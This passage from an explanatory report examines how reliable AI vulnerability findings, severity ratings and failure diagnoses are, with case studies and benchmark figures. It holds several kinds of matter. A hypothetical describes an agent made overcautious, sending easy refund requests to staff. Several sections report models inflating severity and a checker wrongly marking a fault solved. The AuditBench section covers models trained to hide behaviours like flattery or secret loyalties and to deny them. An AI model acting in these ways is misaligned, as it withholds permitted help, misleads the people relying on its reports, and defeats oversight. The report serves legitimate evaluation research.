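4. *Public record.* A flaw that the maintainers accept as a vulnerability usually gets an entry in the CVE list, an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, or an advisory on GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally defers to maintainers when they disagree with it about severity.

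Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on its disclosure dashboard. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows can't be read as successive stages, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside triage, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and many findings that the firms judged real are still waiting. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied, possibly to reject the report. A patch is better evidence that somebody thought the flaw worth fixing, but patches take time, so the patch count of 629 doesn't measure accuracy.

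### Most of the reviewed findings are real

By 22 May 2026, Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. According to the article, Echo, a software security company, warned that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample.

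Anthropic's own figures support that warning. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. Findings with those ratings made up roughly nine in ten of those reviewed, but only 27% of all candidates. The 90.8% therefore mostly describes flaws that the model rated as serious.

By November the share judged real had risen to 94.2%, though about 31,600 candidates had not yet completed outside triage. The type of flaw probably explains part of this high rate. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. A standard testing tool detects these errors while the program runs, so the model can check its suspicion before reporting it. There is no equivalent tool for detecting a missing identity check in the airline's agent, so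 a model looking for that kind of weakness might raise many more false alarms.

"Real" is also a broad category here, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, users rarely run the affected code. Anthropic counts them because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers do, and it describes the rate as only one proxy for impact.

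The model can also find the same flaw more than once. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger of 7,349 entries, so more than a fifth of the entries were duplicates. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates.

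### Claude's severity ratings are often too high

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had given the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports, and a rating within one level of Claude's in 98%. Later comparisons gave quite different results.

| Findings | Who checked Claude's rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 198 reports, April | Anthropic's contractors | 89% had the same rating |
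| 1,752 that Mythos rated high or critical, May | Mostly outside firms | 62% were real and high or critical |
| 27 flaws with CVE entries | Maintainers and independent scorers | 48% had the same rating |
| 1,868 findings in the ledger, November | Outside firms | 88% had the same rating |

The May figure counts false findings as failures. Of the 1,587 real findings, reviewers confirmed 1,094 (69%) as high or critical severity and rated the rest lower.

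In the November data, however, the firms agreed that 96% of the findings Claude had rated high or critical belonged in those two levels. This improvement may come more from selection than from better ratings. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which lists flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes high and critical ones. If a firm lowers a finding to medium or low, Anthropic has less reason to add it to the ledger soon.

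Agreement was well below 88% for the 302 findings in the ledger that Claude rated critical. The firms upheld only 170 of those ratings (56%), lowering 110 to high and 22 to medium or low. Overall agreement still reached 88% because Claude and the firms both rated more than half of the 1,868 findings high. Claude gave the higher rating in 169 of the 225 disagreements.

The public ratings were even less favourable. Help Net Security reports that Mythos's ratings differed from the public ones for 14 of the 27 flaws and were higher for 13 of those. Of the eight flaws Mythos rated critical, only one kept that rating. In Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, Mythos rated a flaw critical that the maintainers rated low. An attacker would first have needed a privileged internal credential, which made the flaw much less dangerous in practice.

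The 27 flaws are a small sample and were among the first to get CVE entries, so they may not be typical. A larger set of findings gives a similar result. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among ledger findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two levels, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

Other companies' models also tend to overstate the severity of flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They used the code of a single production service, whose flaws were not public at the time, and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws across all the combinations. Feedback from maintainers suggested that the models typically overstated severity, though not always.

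Galea Curmi and Wilde give two reasons. A model may lack information about some of the safeguards that limit the harm, and maintainers may already know about a risk and have accepted it. Reading the same code more carefully might not fix either problem, because the missing information may not be in the code.

The study also shows that AI tools vary widely in quality. Depending on the combination, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security findings were false, uncertain or impossible to prove. The combination that found the most flaws found only 160 of the 265 in two runs.

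### Contractors and maintainers are different kinds of expert

Contractors agreed with Claude on 89% of ratings, while the public ratings matched on only 48%. The two groups looked at different findings, which may explain some of the gap. Their knowledge also differs. A security contractor can reproduce a flaw and work out what an attacker could do with it, while a maintainer also knows how people install the program, what protects it in normal use, and what users should avoid according to its documentation.

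Mythos rated a flaw in MinIO, a data-storage program, as critical. An outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers settled on medium. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would already have needed an administrator-level credential, and could only have read data.

Anthropic offers a similar explanation on its dashboard. Maintainers often have their own severity rules that Claude can't see, so one project may rate a flaw critical when another would rate it low. Anthropic says the outside firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take this context into account. The MinIO case suggests that they don't always account for all of it.

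Neither the contractors nor the maintainers are neutral. Claude's rating is on the report before any outside review, so it may sway a contractor who sees it toward the same rating. Maintainers often wrote the code themselves and have to fix it, so an overloaded team has a reason to judge a flaw minor.

Still, the airline would need both kinds of expert for its own agent, because a security contractor alone could confirm that a weakness is real but not judge how urgent it is.

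### The curl case

The curl project shows what maintainers do with a complete report. Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the first Mythos scan of curl's code in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", which only the AI had confirmed. Curl's security team spent hours reviewing them and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three others were false positives that described limitations already covered in curl's documentation, and the team considered the fifth "just a bug".

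The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, which Stenberg found very well explained, with hardly any false positives. It noted that flaws were unlikely in the most heavily tested parts of the code, and Mythos found none there. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the AI tools curl had already used, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year. But those tools were used first, when there were easier bugs to find. Stenberg considers AI tools in general far better at this work than traditional code analysers.

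Five findings are too few to estimate precision well, and they don't show what Mythos missed. Curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Even if a few of those entered the code after the scan, Mythos's five findings were far from a complete list.

In November, curl received a much larger batch from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on all 45 claimed vulnerabilities in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

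| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The maintainers judged that 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something that needed fixing, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. But they counted only 5 (11%) as vulnerabilities. The scanner was much better at finding faults than at identifying which ones experts would call vulnerabilities.

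The 11% probably reflects a harsh test. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs of its kind, so few serious flaws remain to be found. Its maintainers had also recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, partly because of the flood of reports. The scanner's severity ratings were close to the maintainers', with 44 of its findings rated low and one medium. The main difference was over whether minor problems counted as security problems at all. The maintainers classed 80% of this batch as "just a bug", compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports they received earlier in the year.

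Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. But in September, a researcher at Anthropic had already used the same scanner to find what Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg's account appears alongside *Scrutinize our assessments*, his guide to how the project handles reports. A project that judged the scanner only by its 11% might have stopped using it and missed this kind of flaw.

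### Right verdict, wrong reason

Even when a model correctly identifies code as vulnerable, its explanation can be wrong. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 114 known vulnerabilities whose root causes human experts had verified. Each model received both the vulnerable and repaired code, classified the code as vulnerable or not, and explained why. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with the verified cause.

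Wrong reasoning lay behind 30.3% of the correct verdicts. Lu and colleagues had experts review 400 of GPT-5's comparisons. GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the cases it had marked as mismatches and 1.5% of those it had marked as matches. Correcting for these errors would lower the 30.3% to about 29%.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a piece of code as vulnerable but blamed the wrong instruction and described the one that contained the flaw as "good practice". A verdict-only score would count this as a success, but under BenchGuard's matching rules it would be a partial match at best.

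The ten models ranged from small or old ones, such as GPT-3.5, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Current models may well do better, so the 30.3% shouldn't be applied to Mythos. But the high rates of real findings on Anthropic's dashboard don't rule out the same problem. A firm that reproduces a flaw shows that the program misbehaves, so the finding could count as real even if the model's account of the cause was wrong.

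### Can models do the checking?

Finding flaws is now much faster than reviewing them. Anthropic names human capacity to validate findings as its bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Models could do more of the review, but they sometimes accept false findings and reject real ones.

Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own findings and discard any that failed the recheck. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, but later review found that 680 of them (55%) were correct. Fewer distinct flaws were lost than this suggests, because many of the rejected reports duplicated ones the model had kept. After removing duplicates within each run, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and discarded 455, about one in ten of the confirmed total.

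Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily make checks more reliable. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), groups of AI agents tried to disprove about 171 suspected flaws in widely used software before anyone reported them. They rejected about 79%. But all ten dedicated reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use. A separate agent that hadn't seen their discussion then built and tested the software and found that the flaw wasn't there.

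If each of the ten reviewers had a 30% chance of being wrong about this flaw, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about six in a million. A unanimous mistake is much more likely when reviewers share a model, a training history or a misleading description of the problem. Agarwal cites research in which pairs of models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and more capable models shared more of their errors.

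Agents can also agree to reject a real flaw. Reviewers in the same project unanimously dismissed a finding in lcms2, a colour-management library. Agarwal's process later revived the finding, and it received a CVE entry. We can't estimate how often such mistakes happen from two striking cases in one person's project, but the cases do show that a unanimous vote can't replace a test. After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal required testing for security findings, however many agents had approved them.

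## When machine and expert disagree, how can you tell who is right?

A model and an expert can agree and both be wrong, as the ten AI reviewers of the OpenSSL flaw were. In the airline's refund trace, suppose the true cause is the wrong fare rules at step 4, not the false statement at step 9. If each reader marks one step, there are four possible combinations:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
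|---|---|---|
| They agree | Both mark step 4 | Both mark step 9 |
| They disagree | The model marks step 4 and the expert marks step 9 | The model marks step 9, and the expert marks step 4 or some other wrong step |

Agreement statistics show how many cases fall in each row, but not how many fall in each column. Sorting cases into columns requires evidence from outside both readers, such as a rerun of the agent with the suspected mistake corrected.

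Most studies treat the human label as the right answer, so every disagreement counts against the model. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a recheck of such disagreements. Of 35 disagreements between o3-mini and the annotators, only the annotators were wrong in 10, and both were wrong in 4. Of 31 involving GPT-4o, the figures were 13 and 1. The human label was wrong in 40% to 45% of the disagreements, though the models were still wrong more often. Nobody rechecked the cases where model and annotators agreed, so any errors they shared remain uncounted.

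A vote among more models can't settle who is right. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models judged how sentences relate to each other in three datasets. All 32 rejected the human reference label on 38, 8 and 4 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one in each dataset. The models may share a misunderstanding, the items may be unusually hard, or the human labels may be wrong. A different kind of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and found that the two kinds tended to disagree with the human labels on the same items.

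How well a model agrees with humans also depends on which humans rate the material. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. One model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers'. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the difference. Agreement with a panel therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's scores are correct.

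### Descriptions that fit but aren't true

An older study of image models shows how to check a diagnosis without relying on anyone's opinion of it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos, then used two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar photos on which it made many errors. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen errors.

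Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photos, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they described one kind of photo they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the photos that matched. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

The researchers then looked for up to 40 new photos matching each hypothesis. They found at least 15 photos for 136 of the hypotheses and discarded the rest. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on comparison photos of the same object.

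| Source of the group | Hypotheses that were correct | Average number of photos matching the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. In the table, hypotheses fitted the PlaneSpot and Domino groups equally well, but the shares that proved correct were quite different. Across hypotheses from both tools, the correlation between fit and correctness was just 0.06. Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses from both tools.

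The students often disagreed as well. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the tools' groups, and all three wrote different ones for 30%. The 25% is generous, because two hypotheses counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

### Why a good description can be false

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools mislead people because they are designed to find errors. Among photos of any one kind, the tools tend to pick those the model got wrong, so the viewer sees an unrepresentative sample.

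The airline could run into the same problem. Suppose its agent fails in 10% of all conversations, and also in 10% of the 1,000 conversations about bookings made through a travel agency. A tool that searches for similar failures picks out 18 of the 100 failed travel-agency conversations and 2 of the successful ones. "Bookings made through a travel agency" describes all 20. But the agent does no worse on these bookings than on any others, and the reader never sees the other 898 successful conversations.

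Experts who read only failed traces can make this mistake without using a tool. If 40% of all customers book through an agency, about 40% of the failed traces will involve one even if agencies have nothing to do with the failures. A model and an expert could both link agency bookings to the failures and be wrong for the same reason.

### Testing a pattern on fresh cases

To test a suspected pattern, the airline can turn it into a prediction and check it on new conversations.

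1. *Make a prediction.* For example, the agent will answer refund questions wrongly more often when the customer has two bookings.
2. *Gather fresh cases that fit.* Someone selects conversations with two bookings without knowing whether the agent succeeded. The selection should include cases that might contradict the pattern, such as two bookings with very different destinations.
3. *Gather a comparison sample in the same way.* This could be a random sample of all refund conversations.
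4. *Compare the results.* Johnson and colleagues use the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on all cases − accuracy on cases that fit the pattern

Suppose the agent answers 90% of all refund questions correctly, but only 26 of 40 (65%) when the customer has two bookings. The gap is 25 percentage points, above the 20-point threshold from the photo study. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from about 50% to 78%, so the gap could be about 12 to 40 points. The weakness is almost certainly real, but the gap may be under 20 points.

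A 20-point threshold would be far too high for rare, serious failures. If the agent skips the identity check in 0.1% of all conversations but 1% of those with a rushed customer, the gap is only 0.9 points even though the failure is ten times as common. The airline should base its threshold on how serious the failure is, and consider the ratio of the failure rates as well as the gap. It will also need many more than 40 conversations to measure rates this low.

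Fresh cases are most useful for settling a disagreement when the two diagnoses predict different results. Suppose the model blames the refund errors on customers having two bookings, while the expert blames long fare rules. Most of the failed traces have both features, so both explanations fit. The airline could test them by running 40 new conversations of each type:

| | Short fare rules | Long fare rules |
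|---|---|---|
| One booking | 2 failures | 3 failures |
| Two bookings | 14 failures | 15 failures |

The failure rate is 36% with two bookings and 6% with one, but 23% with long fare rules and 20% with short ones. These results would support the model's explanation. If all four failure counts had been similar, neither explanation would have held up. The test would then have exposed the error even if the model and the expert had agreed on one of those explanations.

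### Where the fresh cases come from

The test can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. Johnson and colleagues used a program that ranks photos by how well they match a written description, and it favoured clear, typical images. The model detected broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photos, but in 88% of those the program ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli". They therefore compared each hypothesis's sample with another sample the program had retrieved.

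Comparing the same samples with the whole collection instead lowered the share of correct hypotheses from 51% to 37%. Another search method, which looked for what distinguished a hypothesis from the object in general, found harder photos and raised the share to 68%. Domino ranked first and random errors last every time, so the ranking of the tools is more reliable than any of the percentages.

Finding cases by keyword can also produce a skewed sample. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe a developer who suspects that a toxicity filter wrongly flags comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that refer to the subject less directly. Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to check every comment against a description. The airline could find conversations involving two bookings the same way, as long as the language model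 isn't given information about whether the agent succeeded.

A simpler safeguard is to set some data aside. *EvalTree* (2025) randomly splits a benchmark in two, looks for weaknesses in one part and measures performance on the other. This guards against patterns that arose by chance, but a pattern found in both parts could still depend on something peculiar to that benchmark.

ProbeAgent goes further by building new cases, called sibling tasks. As in the photo study, a plausible explanation can predict new cases poorly. About half of the errors that Huang and colleagues tested on three or more sibling tasks never recurred.

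Sibling tasks always keep the suspected trigger, so they can show that a mistake recurs but not what causes it. If an agent forgets to save a file in three new tasks that all require a saved file at the end, the mistake clearly recurs. To find out whether a particular condition causes it, researchers would also need similar tasks without that condition.

### Planting the fault

Fresh cases can show that a reported weakness isn't real. They can't reveal weaknesses that nobody reported, but planted faults can help because the right answer is known in advance. The airline could remove the agent's instruction to check identity, confirm that the agent now skips the check, and see whether the model and the expert each report the problem. If only the model does, the expert missed it, whatever the agreement statistics. The test also needs unaltered agents to measure false alarms. Someone has to check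 that these agents don't already have the fault, because the ordinary model in Bloom's self-promotion test did have it.

Success on planted faults is evidence about those faults and the way the researchers planted them. It may not carry over to natural ones. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, planted faults in databases and asked AI agents to find the cause. In one example, an exchange rate that is a day out of date makes daily revenue read \$124 million instead of \$127 million, with no error message. The researchers also tested three of the models on real incidents that people had already fixed:

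| Model | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The three models ranked in the same order on planted faults as on real incidents, but three are too few to show that this would usually happen. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the planted faults than on real incidents, and the other two did much better. One likely reason is that the faults were of different kinds. Nearly all of the ten real incidents in an earlier comparison were queries that ran without an error but didn't do what the user wanted. The planted faults included duplicated records and renamed columns, and some produced error messages.

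An agent can also guess a planted fault from a clue. Across seven models and 896 attempts, the agents named the right cause 431 times. In 75 of those cases, they had looked at less than half of the evidence leading to it. All 75 involved an explicit error, and Kwok and colleagues found that the error message for a renamed column could reveal the cause. These clues are a separate problem from the giveaways that let a word-based classifier find planted faults in agent traces.

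How a fault is planted matters even when the fault is the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. They planted each behaviour in some versions with documents describing it and in others with example conversations showing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

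An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With the best tool, it succeeded in 87% and 83% of attempts on the two sets of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58%, which implies about 31% for the models trained on conversations. A researcher who had planted the behaviours only with documents would have thought the tool far more reliable than it was. Natural misbehaviour might be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted behaviour.

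*VERSE* (2026) reports results for both planted and natural agent failures, but they aren't directly comparable. On 1,354 traces with planted faults, its diagnostic model's first choice of the faulty part of the system was right 62% of the time. On 208 natural failures, its first choice of step matched one that people had marked in only 23% of cases. The second task requires a more precise answer, and its reference labels are human opinions, which could be wrong.

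### Recovering known groups

Some datasets have known weaknesses, so researchers can use them to test a tool without planting a fault in the model. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used four such datasets. In one, most photos of land birds have a land background and most photos of water birds have a water background, so a model tends to make mistakes when the backgrounds are swapped.

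CB-SLICE works on image models that first predict features a person can recognise, such as a bird's size, and then use those features to classify the image. It finds which features contribute most to the wrong answers, groups errors with similar feature predictions, and lists the features that define each group. To score a tool, the researchers took the group that best matched each known weakness and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged there. These are the averages for one type of model:

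| Dataset | Known weaknesses | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 62% | 83% |
| Faces | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 64% | 84% |
| Pets | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 86% | 91% |
| Sums of two digits | Two ones not coloured red, two twos | 41% | 100% |

CB-SLICE's lead was much larger on the digits than on any other dataset, so the digit result alone would exaggerate its advantage. On the digits, the researchers had created the weaknesses themselves by colouring or removing examples.

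The score uses only the best match for each known weakness, so a tool could report many false groups without lowering its score. Konforti and colleagues assessed the unmatched groups only by looking at examples. In one group, the model seemed to misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so that it added 3 and 3 to get 5. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to test on new digits.

The known answers can be incomplete too. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background can't fully explain its errors. CB-SLICE also flagged size, because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. A tool that flagged only the background could still get a perfect score while missing part of the cause.

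### Do language models have patterns worth finding?

A search for failure patterns could also fail because the errors are too scattered to form any. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, checked this using questions that people had already sorted by school subject or mathematical skill. They used two measures for each group:

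coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

A group with high coverage accounts for many of the model's errors, and a high error ratio means the model often fails on that group. The researchers looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, covering 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. Patterns existed, but most errors fell outside them. Both models are old, and the newer one had fewer patterns.

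Four automated methods then tried to describe these known patterns from the models' errors. A language model rated how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings were close to a person's, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.84. The simplest method, asking GPT-4o what all the wrong answers had in common, scored between 2.9 and 3.9 on the school problems. A more elaborate method that clustered the questions first did not score above 3.3 on any dataset. Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions and found that those rated 3 often left out something important and could be misleading.

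They also tested whether people could use such descriptions to predict a model's mistakes. Twenty people decided whether they would trust GPT-3.5 with each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved. The study had no comparison group that skipped the descriptions, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

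Accuracy fell in four subjects, though, including drops from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly cover. To catch this, a test on fresh cases should include near misses, which resemble the pattern but fall outside it, and check whether people can tell them from cases that fit.

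## What happens when a fix rests on the wrong diagnosis?

Suppose the airline skips those tests and acts on the model's diagnosis of the refund trace. Its engineers add an instruction to double-check every statement about refunds, although the agent's mistake was opening the fare rules for the wrong booking.

This could harm the airline in three ways. The engineers spend their time on the wrong part of the agent while the wrong lookups continue. The new instruction may damage conversations that used to go well, for example by making the agent so cautious that it sends easy refund requests to human staff. And if the model that made the diagnosis also checks the result, it may mark the problem as solved because the agent now double-checks its statements. There is good evidence for the first two problems, but much less for the third.

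### Counting what a fix breaks

Rerunning only the cases that failed can't reveal any damage, because those cases weren't working in the first place. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, use a measure that also covers the cases that worked before the fix:

net gain = (failures repaired − successes broken) / all cases

Suppose 40 of 100 airline conversations fail. A fix repairs 10 of them but breaks 6 of the 60 that had succeeded. An engineer who reran only the failures would report that the fix recovered 25% of them, but the overall success rate rises by only 4 percentage points. Even that gain could be due to chance, since at least 10 of the 16 changes would be repairs about 23% of the time if repairs and breakages were equally likely.

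A fix that helps an agent that often fails can harm one that rarely does. Suppose a later version of the agent fails in only 10% of conversations, and the fix still repairs 25% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. In every 100 conversations, it would repair 2.5 and break 9, lowering the success rate by 6.5 percentage points.

MemDoctor repairs the memory of an AI assistant that keeps notes on earlier conversations and pictures. After each answer, the model that wrote the notes checks whether the notes it used support the answer. If a fact is missing, the model looks for it in notes it didn't retrieve, then in earlier versions of its notes. If no note ever held the fact correctly, the model attributes the error to the writing stage. It then repairs whichever stage it identified and answers again. The model checks every answer because it isn't told whether its first one was right.

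The assistant first got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong and 1,244 right. MemDoctor repaired 94 of the wrong answers (20%) and broke 44 of the right ones (3.5%), which raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points overall. The new errors offset nearly half of the repairs, despite the low breakage rate, because the assistant had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

The gains were also uneven. Accuracy rose by 27 points on questions about conflicting information but fell by 4.3 points on questions the assistant should have declined to answer, because later rounds of checking overturned correct refusals. An airline whose agent must refuse ineligible refunds would need to measure accuracy on refusals separately.

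### Effort in the wrong place

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often a failure begins somewhere other than where it appears. They replaced the output of each memory stage with a correct one and checked whether the final answer became correct. This let them trace 394 of the 467 failures. All 394 appeared as wrong answers, but 62% began when the assistant wrote, updated or retrieved a note. An engineer who worked only on how the model answers from its notes would have missed the cause of most of these failures.

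MemDoctor made a similar mistake. Some questions in a second test require a total across several conversations. In 22 failures, the model searched for a note that stated the total instead of searching for the separate items. No such note existed, and in 18 of the 22 cases the model attributed the failure to the writing stage. Accuracy on these questions rose only from 22.9% to 25.7%.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, tested whether a diagnosis leads to the right part of an agent. Their agent handles telecoms support requests in τ²-bench and has five replaceable parts: two prompts, the policy text, the support procedure, and a setting for calling several tools at once. The researchers prepared one replacement for each part, applied the replacements in different orders on 220 training tasks, and recorded which changes helped or hurt over 5,280 runs. From these results, DAAF learned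 to predict from a new trace which replacement, if any, would help.

In 81% of 83 failed test tasks, DAAF picked a part whose replacement repaired the failure. GPT-5.6-luna, a plain language model, did so in 41% of the tasks after reading the whole trace and a description of each part. That is barely better than the 37% expected from picking at random.

"Right" here means the replacement worked in reruns, not that experts agreed with the diagnosis. If the policy text caused a failure but the replacement text was no better, a model that identified the policy as the cause would be marked wrong.

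The researchers then applied each method's choices to all 114 test tasks, including 31 that had succeeded. The 27% and the net gains in this table are calculated from their other figures.

| Method | Failures recovered | Successes broken | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the unchanged agent | 12% | 27% | 1.5 |
| Plain language model | 36% | 19% | 20.8 |
| DAAF without training on effects | 4% | 25% | −3.5 |
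| DAAF | 63% | 3% | 44.7 |

Without its training on the effects of replacements, DAAF could still detect that something had gone wrong, but it had no good basis for choosing which part to replace. It recovered only 4% of failures, compared with 12% for rerunning the agent unchanged, so the wrong replacements seem to have been worse than making no change.

It also broke 25% of the working tasks, but the unchanged agent failed about 27% of the same tasks when it ran again. Most of the 25% could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Testing for damage, like testing for repair, requires rerunning the unchanged agent for comparison.

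### Repairs to models with known faults

Planted faults allow a closer look at the link between diagnosis and repair. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave vision models faults that can occur when someone moves a model to a new system. For example, the images might arrive with inverted colours, or a converter might store some weights in the wrong order. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 could read the weights and run the model on a limited number of images. It had to decide whether anything was wrong and, if so, edit the weights. In every round but the first, it didn't know in advance whether there was a fault.

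Of the 183 runs, 21 used fault-free models, and the agent edited none of them. With so few of these runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 16%. In the other 162 runs, a model counted as repaired if it regained at least 80% of its lost score.

| Agent's diagnosis | Models repaired |
|---|---|
| Correct | 115 of 124 (93%) |
| Partly correct | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Wrong | 0 of 13 |

Repairs were clearly more common when the diagnosis was correct, but the last row gives only limited evidence about what happens when someone acts on a wrong diagnosis. The agent declared 12 of the faulted models healthy, so nearly all of the 13 wrong diagnoses presumably led to no edit, and the missed faults stayed in place. Faults that are easy to identify may also be easy to undo, which would strengthen the link between correct diagnosis and repair even if the diagnosis contributed little.

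The worst damage came from fixes that involve no diagnosis. One such fix retrains a model on a few labelled images, whatever caused the loss of accuracy. Retraining all the weights of fault-free image classifiers lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 percentage points. Another standard fix, recalculating statistics stored inside the model, cut a fault-free object detector's score from 38 to about 12.

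Li and colleagues also tested whether the agent was needed. After the main rounds, they wrote a script that tried a list of known faults and kept any correction that raised the score on both halves of a labelled sample. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulted models, compared with the agent's 33, and neither edited any of the six fault-free models in that comparison. The agent had failed on a detector with six faulty layers, but the script succeeded on it.

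The researchers wrote the script knowing the fault types and the agent's own solutions, while the agent had to work out each fault for itself. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the unchanged script repaired 4. The researchers chose these faults because they were outside the script's list, so the gap would probably be smaller on a typical mix. Still, the result shows that the agent contributed the ability to identify faults nobody had prepared for.

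### When a model checks its own diagnosis

A check can fail because it relies on the same bad evidence as the diagnosis. Suppose an assistant's note labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When a user asks for pictures of frangipani, the assistant finds the note and returns the wrong photo. If it then checks its answer against its notes, the answer looks correct.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by planting false values in notes. Without outside feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. When the researchers told it the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the note still seemed to support the answer. The airline's judge could make the same mistake if it checked the agent's statement against the wrong booking's fare rules.

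This is only indirect evidence about checking a fix. A direct test would apply fixes based on diagnoses known to be wrong, then compare the original judge's verdicts with what really happened.

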